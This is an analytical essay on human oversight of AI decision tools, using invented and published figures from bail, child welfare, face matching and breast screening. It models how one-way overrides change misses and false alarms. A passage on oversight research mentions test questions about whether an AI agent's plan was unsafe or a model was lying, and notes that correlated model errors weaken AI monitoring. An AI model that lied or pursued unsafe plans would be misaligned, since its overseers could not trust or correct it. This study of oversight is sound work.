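# Asymmetric human correction of AI decisions and the errors that remain

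## Two kinds of error and an overseer who corrects only one

Human oversight means that a person watches an AI system's output and can step in when something looks wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that it can add inaccuracies and biases of its own. Here, an *overseer* is a person with the power to change an AI system's output before it takes effect, and an *override* is a final decision by the overseer that differs from the AI's recommendation.

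Many overseers practice *one-way correction*, meaning that all or nearly all of their overrides go in the same direction. A judge who consults a risk tool, for example, may often change "release" to "detain" but hardly ever the reverse. Since a system that sorts cases can make two kinds of error, the obvious worry is that such an overseer corrects only one of them.

### Flags, permits and the errors they produce

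Bail is one example. After an arrest, a court in the United States decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and in many places the judge first sees the result of a statistical tool, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the tool uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime.

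In a simplified model, such a tool has two outputs. A *flag* calls for the cautious action, which in bail is detention, and a *permit* lets the case through, which in bail is release. Actual practice is more complex. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment pair it with a table linking scores to conditions of release, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) rule out detention as an entry in that table. But the same reasoning would apply if a flag meant strict conditions and a permit meant none.

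A case is harmful if the defendant, once released, would do what the court is trying to prevent. A *miss* is a harmful case that the system permits, and a *false alarm* is a harmless case that it flags. Misses tend to be discovered because the released defendant is arrested again. False alarms mostly go undiscovered because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that release would have gone well. Outcome data therefore exist only for permitted cases, a problem that statisticians call *selective labels*.

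Three rates describe how a system performs:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful.
- The *hit rate* is the share of harmful cases that the system flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags.

The base rate depends heavily on what counts as harm. The Pretrial Services Agency (2026), which supervises defendants in Washington, DC, reports that 12% of defendants awaiting trial in the community were rearrested in fiscal year 2025, and 78% of those rearrests were for misdemeanors. Among defendants charged with violent crimes, only 1.3%, or nine people, were rearrested for a violent crime. Both rearrest rates exclude defendants the courts kept in jail, so neither is the base rate for all defendants.

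Now take an invented system that sorts 1,000 cases, 200 of them harmful. On its own, with no overseer, it does this:

| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI flags | 160 (hits) | 80 (false alarms) | 240 |
| AI permits | 40 (misses) | 720 (correct permits) | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 20%, the hit rate is 160/200, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 80/800, or 10%. Of the 240 flags, 80 are wrong, so one flag in three is an error even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%. Of the 760 permits, 40 are wrong, or one in 19. Someone who reviews only the system's flags therefore meets errors far more often than someone who reviews only its permits.

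The share of flags that are false alarms depends largely on the base rate. If the base rate falls to Washington's 12% while the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the system flags 96 of the 120 harmful cases and 88 of the 880 harmless ones. Nearly half its flags are then false alarms, even though it distinguishes harmful from harmless cases as well as before.

A system's *error profile* is the number of errors of each kind, here 40 misses and 80 false alarms, together with the people they affect. Two systems can have the same overall accuracy but different error profiles. This system decides 88% of cases correctly, and so would one with 80 misses and 40 false alarms, but the second would lead to more crime victims and fewer wrongly jailed defendants.

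When an overseer corrects an AI, the final decisions come from a *combined system* of the AI and the overseer. How does one-way correction change the table above, and is the new table better?

### Where one-way correction comes from

Some agencies allow workers to override a risk score in only one direction. Social workers in California complete an assessment that rates a family's risk of future involvement with child protective services as low, moderate, high or very high. Under the instructions from Evident Change, the nonprofit behind the assessment, a worker who thinks the score is too low may raise it by one level, with written reasons and a supervisor's approval. A worker who thinks the score is too high has no option to lower it. Four circumstances, related to the seriousness of the incident or the vulnerability of the child, also put the family at "very high" whatever the score. On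 the assessment form in the *SDM initial risk assessment for abuse neglect policy procedures manual*, from South Australia's Department for Child Protection, workers can likewise use their discretion to raise the level by one but not to lower it.

The restriction applies only to the initial assessment. When workers in California reassess a family later, Evident Change lets them move the risk level one step up or down. Workers also have some discretion, in both directions, over what to do once the risk level is set. For instance, they can decline to open a case on a high-risk family and explain that the family is already getting help from community services.

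A workflow can have a similar effect without any rule about overrides if it shows the overseer only one kind of output. One provision of the European Union's AI Act, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems for remote biometric identification, such as those that pick faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate for police or border authorities can exempt them. The reviewers can catch a false match, but the provision doesn't require anyone to check faces that the system failed to match.

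Appeals work in much the same way. Many data protection laws give people a right to request human review of an automated decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) points out that this leaves individuals to seek review after a decision has already harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. Even if everyone had the means and knowledge to appeal, applicants who wrongly received a benefit would have no reason to, unlike those wrongly refused one.

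An overseer may also be free to correct decisions in either direction but correct mostly in one. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined records on 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Probation officers scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the total placed the person in one of four risk categories. Officers could then move the person to a higher or lower category. They made 27,480 such changes, and about 99% were to a higher category.

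Slightly over half the overrides fell under policies for particular groups, above all people convicted of sex offenses, so they are weaker evidence of individual officers' judgment. But about 98% of the 13,228 purely discretionary overrides also raised the person's category. This is partly because about half the people who received them started in the lowest category and could not be moved down. The highest category is a better test because any override there had to lower the person's category. The instrument placed roughly 22,000 people in the highest category, and officers lowered 33 of them.

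Even a very lopsided count of overrides does not prove that the overseer is biased, because the count also depends on which errors the AI makes. In the running example, an overseer who corrected every error and nothing else would make 80 overrides toward permit and 40 toward flag. If the AI had made only misses, all of a perfect overseer's overrides would be toward flag. The federal figures appear to show bias because officers rarely found anyone in the top category whose score seemed too high, although with this kind of prediction some of those scores must have been.

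When officers could have lowered a score and did not, the missing overrides are evidence about the officers. The same inference doesn't hold for California's initial assessments, because a worker who thought a score far too high had no way to record a lower one.

### What counts as caution

An overseer can lean toward leniency too. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation by Guay and Parent of a different risk tool, covering 3,646 people in Canada who were on probation or had left custody. Staff overrode the tool in 237 cases, and 144 of those overrides, about three in five, lowered the risk level. That split is too even to count as one-way correction, but it shows that overrides do not always lean upward. The biometric check and the appeal both push toward permitting, since they can only undo an action against someone.

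Calling decisions to detain, refuse or investigate "cautious" can mislead, because it treats holding back as safe, and holding back is seldom safe for everyone. Detention protects the public from a defendant who would have offended, but it also keeps a harmless defendant in jail for weeks or months. Evident Change's *VT SDM Procedures Manual* (2022), written for child-welfare staff in Vermont, is unusual in stating which way to err. When the evidence is unclear and the worker cannot get more, the worker is to "respond in the most protective manner". This rule is clear, but it assumes that the more protective response will harm the child less if it is mistaken.

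The AI Act contains a similar assumption. Overseers must be able, where appropriate, to interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The meaning is clear for a robot arm, but a system that approves welfare payments has no obvious safe state, because nobody gets paid while it is stopped.

### Why law and policy rely on human override

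Governments want two conflicting things from automated decisions: the accuracy and consistency of a fixed procedure, and someone to notice when the procedure does not fit a particular person. A human with the power to override seems to offer both. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. For many of these systems, including ones used in criminal justice, the duty applies from December 2, 2027, after a 16-month postponement described in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

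Such policies seldom specify which errors the human should correct. Green's three groups differ in how much human involvement they demand, not in whether it should correct misses or false alarms. The developer of COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, encouraged staff to "override the computed risk as appropriate", without specifying whether they should raise or lower it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists four conditions for effective oversight: operators need the means to intervene, adequate information, real authority to override, and intentions that suit the role. An overseer could meet all four without anyone having decided how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss.

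The AI Act names one human failing, *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that singling it out may push developers to design systems that encourage overseers to correct too much, which would harm both the organization using the system and the people subject to its decisions. Their concern is how often overseers override the system. A warning against trusting the machine doesn't address which kind of decision they override, so an overseer can still distrust every permit and accept every flag.

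Green's own objection is more basic: most of the research he reviews indicates that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. Green argues that oversight policies therefore protect flawed systems, because officials can adopt a tool they do not trust on the grounds that a human will check it, then blame the human when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight in writing, with evidence that the oversight works, and win public approval before using either.

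Green also cites evidence that oversight can work. In an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. His point about judges also needs more evidence before it counts against them. A higher detention rate harms people who would otherwise have gone home, but it doesn't show how many of them would have offended. To call the overrides mistakes, we have to know how many came from the 40 misses and how many from the 720 correct permits.

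## Which errors survive: the arithmetic of one-way correction

An overseer who can only turn permits into flags cannot change the cases that the AI has already flagged. The overseer can affect only the 760 cases that the AI permitted, of which 40 are misses and 720 are correct. Flagging a miss removes an error, and flagging a correct permit creates one.

### The combined rates

The overseer flags a fraction *a* of the AI's misses and a fraction *b* of its correct permits. The AI's own hit rate is *h*, and its false-alarm rate is *f*.

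The AI flags a share *h* of the harmful cases, and those flags stand. It permits the remaining 1 − *h*, and the overseer then flags a share *a* of those. The same steps work for the harmless cases, so the combined system has:

- hit rate = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*
- false-alarm rate = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

Since *a* and *b* cannot be negative, neither rate can fall, so the overseer can remove misses or add false alarms but cannot do the reverse. Every false alarm the AI made survives. Even a perfect overseer, who flagged all 40 misses and none of the 720 correct permits, would leave 80 of the AI's 120 errors in place.

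Now suppose a more realistic overseer catches half of the AI's misses (*a* = 0.5) and wrongly flags a tenth of its correct permits (*b* = 0.1). That makes 20 good overrides and 72 bad ones:

| After one-way correction | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final flags | 180 (hits) | 152 (false alarms) | 332 |
| Final permits | 20 (misses) | 648 (correct permits) | 668 |
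| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The hit rate rises from 80% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%. Misses halve from 40 to 20, but false alarms nearly double from 80 to 152, so total errors rise from 120 to 172.

The overrides lower the share of released people who turn out to be harmful from 5% to about 3%, but they also put 72 harmless people in jail. The 3% figure doesn't count those 72 people, so a court might well take the overrides for a success.

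### What the overrides have to achieve

This overseer has some skill and is five times as likely to flag a miss as a correct permit, but correct permits outnumber misses by 18 to one. The overrides remove 40*a* errors and add 720*b*, so the total falls only if *a*/*b* is greater than 18. An overseer who catches half the misses reduces the total only if they wrongly flag fewer than 20 of the 720 harmless defendants whom the AI permitted.

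With a base rate of *p*, the general condition is:

*a*/*b* > [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)] / [*p* × (1 − *h*)]

The right-hand side is the number of correct permits for every miss. It grows when harm is rarer. At Washington's 12%, with *h* and *f* unchanged, the AI makes 24 misses and 792 correct permits, so *a*/*b* would have to exceed 33. It also grows when the AI gets better at finding harmful cases. At the original rate of harm, a hit rate of 90% instead of 80% would leave only 20 misses, and *a*/*b* would have to exceed 36. A better AI therefore needs a more discerning overseer, or the overrides will do more harm than they would with a worse AI.

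The calculations so far count a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept. Suppose instead that a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Of the overseer's 92 overrides, 20 prevent misses and 72 cause false alarms. Although most of the overrides are wrong, together they do more good than harm as long as 20*k* is greater than 72, meaning that *k* is above 3.6. For other override rates, the threshold is 18 × *b*/*a*.

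Whether 3.6 is a lot, and so whether the overrides are justified, depends on how harm is defined. Many people would put *k* far higher for a serious violent crime, but it's hard to see how one missed court date could outweigh nearly four people spending weeks in jail.

The 3.6 is also an average over all 92 overrides, so the weakest ones may fail the test even if the batch as a whole passes. It also doesn't show whether a lower threshold in the AI would have prevented the same misses with fewer false alarms, or whether *b* is higher for some groups of defendants than for others.

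### Clearing flags instead of adding them

Some overseers can only clear flags, like the reviewers who confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. Suppose such an overseer clears a share *c* of the AI's false alarms and mistakenly clears a share *d* of its hits. The combined hit rate is then *h* × (1 − *d*), and the combined false-alarm rate is *f* × (1 − *c*). All of the AI's misses survive, and the overseer can add more by clearing hits.

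With the same skill as before (*c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1), this overseer clears 40 of the 80 false alarms and 16 of the 160 hits. This leaves 56 misses and 40 false alarms, or 96 errors, compared with 120 for the AI alone. Equally skilled overseers can therefore raise or lower the total depending on which cases they review. The AI's flags include only two hits for each false alarm, so *c*/*d* has to exceed 2, rather than 18, for the total to fall. Clearing flags reduces the overall harm as long as a miss is less than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

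Medicine has long used both arrangements, because doctors often combine two tests for the same disease. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe two rules for doing so in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Under the OR rule, or "believe the positive", a patient counts as ill if either test is positive. Under the AND rule, or "believe the negative", both tests must be positive. An overseer who can only add flags applies the OR rule to the AI's decision and their own, and an overseer who can only clear flags applies the AND rule.

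Under the OR rule, a second test cannot change a positive result, so a clinic can save money by giving it only to people who tested negative. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a paper on COVID-19, gives the combined hit rate for this procedure as one minus the product of the two tests' miss rates. This is the formula for adding flags, with the second test's own hit rate in place of *a*. The substitution is valid only if the two tests err independently.

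Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modeled the same two rules in firms, with two managers screening good and bad projects. In a polyarchy, either manager can accept a project. In a hierarchy, both must approve it. Polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones. If release counts as the project, a judge who can only turn "release" into "detain" forms a hierarchy with the risk tool, since a "detain" from either one is enough to block release.

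Sah and Stiglitz also found that the choice between the rules depends only on the projects on which the two managers disagree, because both rules give the same answer when they agree. The firm should require one approval if those disputed projects are worth accepting on average, and two if they aren't. In the bail example, the disputed cases are the 92 people whom the AI would release and the overseer would detain. Of these, 72 are harmless and 20 are harmful, which gives the same ratio of 3.6 as before.

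### Correcting in both directions

The obvious remedy for one-way correction is to let the overseer correct both kinds of error. Suppose that the overseer who flags half the misses and a tenth of the correct permits also clears half the false alarms and a tenth of the hits:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Overseer only adds flags | 20 | 152 | 172 |
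| Overseer only clears flags | 56 | 40 | 96 |
| Overseer does both | 36 | 112 | 148 |

Two-way correction leaves 148 errors, fewer than the 172 left when people can only add flags, but more than the AI makes alone. Adding and clearing flags affect different cases, so their effects on the total can be summed, and gains from one don't make the other more accurate. Here, adding flags creates a net 52 errors and clearing them removes a net 24.

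Even when errors are weighted by severity, at least one of the two-way overseer's two kinds of override does harm, whatever the value of *k*. Adding flags reduces the weighted error total only if *k* is above 3.6, and clearing them reduces it only if *k* is below 2.5. Between those values both do harm, so the best policy is to have no overrides.

A more skillful overseer could improve results both by adding flags and by clearing them. Adding flags helps when *k* exceeds 18 × *b*/*a*, and clearing them helps when *k* is less than half of *c*/*d*. Some value of *k* meets both conditions only if *a*/*b* multiplied by *c*/*d* is greater than 36. The overseer in the example reaches only 5 × 5, or 25. The threshold of 36 is the ratio of the AI's odds of flagging a harmful case (4 to 1) to its odds of flagging a harmless one (1 to 9). The better the AI separates harmful cases from harmless ones,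 the more skillful an overseer must be for corrections in both directions to help.

Some human reviewers do meet that standard. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader was a commercial AI in about half the cases and another radiologist in the rest. The second readers could accept marks, dismiss them or add new ones, and their decision was final. Counting each breast separately, they made 1,760 decisions:

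| First reader's result | Number | Second reader changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses | 52 | 20 |
| Correct permits | 998 | 55 |
| False alarms | 394 | 193 |
| Hits | 316 | 13 |

Errors fell from 446 to 301, entirely because of the dismissals, which removed 193 false alarms and created 13 misses. If the hospital had kept the second readers' added flags and ignored their dismissals, errors would have risen to 481, because the readers wrongly flagged 55 healthy breasts while catching 20 cancers. Added flags reduce total harm here if a missed cancer is more than 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm, and dismissals reduce it if a missed cancer is less than about 15 times as bad. Between those two ratios, correcting in both directions is best.

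But the range depends on the sample. About 21% of the readings involved a cancer, compared with the 0.6% prevalence that Sossavi and colleagues use to represent ordinary screening. If the second readers kept the same override rates at 0.6%, they would add about 120 false alarms for each extra cancer they caught. Sossavi and colleagues warn against carrying the rates over, since readers who see many cancers may be more vigilant. Even so, the ratio of harmless to harmful cases would change so much that the readers would have to become far more selective to compensate.

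### When the overseer and the AI miss the same cases

Sah and Stiglitz concluded from their model that an organization with enough fallible reviewers, arranged in the right way, could screen projects perfectly if not for the cost. They multiply the reviewers' error rates together, which is valid only if the reviewers err independently. That is a strong assumption to make about an AI and its overseer.

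Suppose an overseer working alone would flag 80% of harmful defendants, the same share as the AI. If the overseer reads the same file as the AI, they will probably catch a smaller share of the AI's 40 misses. Those defendants looked harmless to the AI, perhaps because they had short records and steady jobs, and many of them will look harmless to the overseer too. If the overseer also misses 20 of them, *a* is 0.5, even though the overseer's hit rate over all harmful cases is still 80%. Only eight would remain if the overseer caught 80% of the AI's misses.

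Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, which is zero when the errors are independent and one when two reviewers miss exactly the same cases. A correlation of only 0.375 is enough to raise the number of shared misses from eight to 20.

Fanshawe and colleagues' study of a stool test for bowel cancer shows how a second check can add false alarms without finding more cases. In records of 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the test twice, the first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests had erred independently, counting either positive result would have raised the hit rate from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the hit rate stayed at 90%, and 48 more patients without cancer tested positive. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating a test is an extreme case of consulting a similar opinion.

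Correlation also reduces the harm from one-way correction, because it applies to false alarms as well. If the overseer tends to flag the same harmless people as the AI, many of the overseer's false alarms fall on people who already have a flag, and *b* goes down. Suppose the overseer and the AI each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With independent errors, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1. With a correlation of 0.375 among both harmful and harmless cases, *a* drops to 0.5 and *b* to about 0.06. The ratio of *a* to *b* is 8 in both cases, so correlation reduces the good and the harm that overrides do by the same proportion.

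The overlap does the most damage when it is greater among harmful cases than among harmless ones, because the benefits of overrides then shrink faster than their harms. In the bowel-cancer data, the correlation was higher among patients with cancer (0.67) than among those without (0.48).

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by generative models, gives reasons to expect that people and AI systems share some of their errors but not all. It cites Knight and Leveson's finding that programming teams make correlated mistakes even when they work separately, which Eckhardt and Lee explained by inputs that are hard for everyone. But people and models learn in different ways from different data, so they may not find all the same inputs hard.

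Evidence from breast screening supports both expectations. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on errors shared by clinicians and language models, cites evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. But van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Because the sample left out cancers that both had missed, it can show that AI and people tend to miss different kinds of cancer, but not how often they miss the same ones.

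*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether people can catch an AI's mistakes. It collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% for Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the panels were right only 37% of the time. Not all the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the 37% isn't strictly *a*, but it shows that an overseer's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to how many AI errors they will catch.

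Panels that saw the AI's suggestions caught fewer of its errors. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, they were right on 21% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, though they became more accurate on the questions it had got right. They detected fewer of the unsafe plans (81%, down from 90%) and correctly passed more of the safe ones. Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and brought no significant gain where they were wrong.

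The second readers in the mammography study could also see what the first reader had marked. They kept the flag on 96% of the cancers the first reader had found and flagged 38% of those the first reader had missed. Part of that gap must reflect cancers that are hard for anyone to see. Part may reflect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. The counts don't show how much each contributes. A hospital could reduce anchoring by having the second reader decide before seeing any marks, but that would not make faint tumors easier to see.

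Replacing the human overseer with a second AI may increase the overlap in errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the human panels and a model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as they become more capable.

To estimate *a* for its own overseers, an agency has to compare the overseers' errors with the AI's on the same cases, and few agencies have the data to do this. Manufacturers of medical tests typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* finds no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires a count of shared errors. Separate accuracy figures for a risk tool and for the judges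 who use it, however precise, don't show whether the judges would catch 32 of the tool's 40 misses or hardly any.

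## A moved threshold or new information: the signal detection model

In the running example, the overseer who adds flags cuts misses from 40 to 20 and raises false alarms from 80 to 152. Many risk tools compute a score and flag everyone above a cutoff, so an agency could make a similar trade without an overseer by lowering the cutoff. Unless the overseer chooses whom to flag better than a lower cutoff would, the agency is paying someone to do what it could do by changing a setting.

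Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study judgments made on uncertain evidence, offers a way to check whether human reviewers add new information or only move the threshold for flagging. It separately measures how well a decision maker distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones and how readily they flag cases.

### Two curves and a criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that a decision maker reduces everything they know about a case to one number, the strength of the evidence that it is harmful. Harmful cases score higher on average, but scores vary within each group, so some harmless cases score higher than some harmful ones. In the simplest version of the theory, each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. The decision maker chooses a point on the scale, called the *criterion*, and flags every case above it.

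*Sensitivity* (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero the curves coincide and flagging is no better than chance. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but d′ stays the same because the curves have not moved.

Nobody can see the curves, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to work out d′ and the criterion. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Then:

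- d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *c* is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A decision maker with a positive *c* requires more evidence than the midpoint before flagging, and one with a negative *c* requires less.

The AI in the example has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and a *c* of −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or 0.22. The same sums for the three kinds of overseer give:

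| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Overseer only adds flags | 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 |
| Overseer only clears flags | 72% | 5% | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| Overseer does both | 82% | 14% | 2.00 | 0.08 |

When the overseer adds flags, sensitivity barely changes and the criterion drops by 0.42. The overrides amount to almost nothing but a criterion shift.

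### The AI with a lower threshold

If the AI's threshold were lowered until it wrongly flagged 19% of harmless defendants, as the AI and overseer do together, its d′ would still be 2.12. Its *z*(hit rate) would then be 2.12 − 0.88, or about 1.25, which is a hit rate of 89%. The AI alone would miss about 21 harmful defendants, compared with 20 for the AI and overseer together, so having someone read 760 files prevents about one more miss than lowering the threshold would.

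The overseer may still know something the AI doesn't, because two kinds of overseer could have made those 92 overrides. One reads the same facts as the AI and ranks people the same way, but uses a lower threshold for flagging them. This overseer would catch about 19 of the AI's 40 misses while wrongly flagging 72 people. The other has independent evidence, perhaps from talking to the defendant, that is weaker than the AI's. Catching half the misses while wrongly flagging a tenth of the correct permits corresponds to a d′ of 1.28.

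The second overseer has a lot of useful information. If two independent sources of evidence are weighed ideally, their combined sensitivity is √(d′₁² + d′₂²), which here is 2.48. At the same 19% false-alarm rate, a system with that sensitivity would miss 11 people. The actual system misses 20 because the overseer sees only "flag" or "permit" rather than a score, leaves every flag alone and needs little evidence to override a permit. A flat d′ therefore means that the final decisions gained little from the overseer, who may still have had useful information.

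The AI's scores for the people the overseer flagged would help distinguish a moved threshold from new information. If nearly all of those scores are just under the cutoff, the overseer is moving the threshold. If the scores are spread across the range below the cutoff, and the flagged people prove harmful more often than their scores predict, the overseer has information that the AI lacks. But no one can observe whether people who were detained would have proved harmful, so researchers who make this comparison with real judges need a way to handle the missing outcomes.

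Mammography has no such gap when the cancers are known in advance, and second readers can clearly add information. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the first readers' pooled counts give a d′ of 1.65, and the second readers' final decisions raise it to 2.06. The second readers' added flags alone would have raised it to 1.82. If the first readers had instead lowered their threshold to produce the same number of false alarms as with those added flags, they would have missed about 43 cancers, compared with 32 after the additions. One-way correction can therefore do more than move a threshold, at least when the overseer is a trained radiologist looking at the image itself.

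### One criterion after a flag, another after a permit

An overseer who sees the AI's output should take it into account. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) proposed a model of how a person might do this, the *contingent criterion* model. The machine decides first, and the person then weighs their own evidence, using one criterion if the machine has flagged the case and another if it has permitted it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the kind of work this model fits, in which operators in power plants, factories and cockpits respond when an automated monitor raises an alert.

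The best place for each criterion follows from the AI's record. Its correct permits outnumber its misses by 18 to 1, so the odds are 18 to 1 against harm before the overseer looks at the case. The overseer's evidence favors harm by 5 to 1, for example, if it is five times as common among harmful people as among harmless ones. Multiplying the 1 to 18 odds of harm by this 5 to 1 ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which combine the AI's decision with the overseer's evidence. They are still 18 to 5 against harm. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the overseer should override a permit only when their evidence favors harm by more than 18 to 1.

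After a flag, the odds of harm start at 160 to 80, or 2 to 1. The overseer should clear the flag only if their evidence favors harmlessness by more than 2 to 1.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement, gives the formula for converting these ratios into positions on the evidence scale. The criterion *c* is the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by the person's own d′. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.28, the ideal criterion is 2.26 after a permit and −0.54 after a flag. The overseer in the example uses 0.64 after a permit, and so flags anyone when the evidence against them is stronger than about 2.3 to 1. With the ideal criterion, the same person would override three or four permits instead of 92, and about two of those overrides would be right.

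A low criterion can still be reasonable if misses are worse than false alarms. On average, the 92 overrides jail 3.6 harmless people for each harmful one. In the model, the weakest overrides jail about eight, because the evidence favors harm by only 2.3 to 1 and the starting odds are 18 to 1 that the person is harmless. An agency that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would reject these weakest overrides.

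By the same calculation, the AI is set as if a miss were 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because at its threshold there are 2.5 harmless people for each harmful one. The overseer acts as if a miss were about eight times as bad. Someone who applied that weighting consistently to the same evidence would clear only five or six of the AI's 240 flags and add 92, so about 94% of their overrides would add flags.

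A lopsided record of corrections can therefore come from a disagreement about how bad each kind of error is, even if the evidence was read correctly. If the agency agrees with the overseer, it can get most of the benefit of the corrections by lowering the AI's threshold. If it doesn't, the overseer is applying a policy the agency never adopted, perhaps because the overseer will take the blame for a miss.

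Strict one-way correction goes further, because the overseer applies a criterion to the AI's permits but lets every flag stand. In the model, this sets the criterion after a flag to minus infinity, which is right only if clearing a flag could never be worth the risk or if the overseer's evidence is worthless once the AI has flagged someone.

The model also explains why the overseer who corrects in both directions has a lower d′ in the table than the AI. That overseer overturns a permit on evidence of 2.3 to 1 for harm and clears a flag on evidence of 2.3 to 1 against harm. Given what the AI found, the overseer therefore jails some people with an 11% chance of being harmful and releases others with a 47% chance. To treat people with the same risk alike, the overseer would need two criteria whose ratios differ by a factor of 36. They differ by a factor of about five, so the overseer gives the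 AI's opinion far too little weight.

### How people use an aid in the laboratory

Underweighting of this kind is common in experiments. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), volunteers judged whether pictures made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The difference was slight, because each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant color. Each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an automated aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. After every picture, they learned whether they had been correct.

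Three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 people, gave similar results. Volunteers were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied the aid.

Bartlett and McCarley then compared the volunteers' sensitivity with what seven rules for combining the two opinions would have produced. The rules needed only the sensitivity of the aid and of each person working alone. Pooled over the three experiments, the differences were:

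| Rule for combining the two judgments | Rule's d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---:|
| Average the strength of both sides' evidence, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Average the strength of both sides' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Use ideal contingent criteria | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | +0.29 |
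| Follow the aid at random, with a probability equal to its reliability | +0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

Only the coin toss did clearly worse than the volunteers. The fourth rule is one-way correction, if "orange" counts as a flag. People who could correct in both directions achieved lower sensitivity than they would have by following this rule.

In two of the experiments, the aid also reported how strong its evidence was. Volunteers seem to have ignored this, since they improved no more than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". In the third experiment, awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

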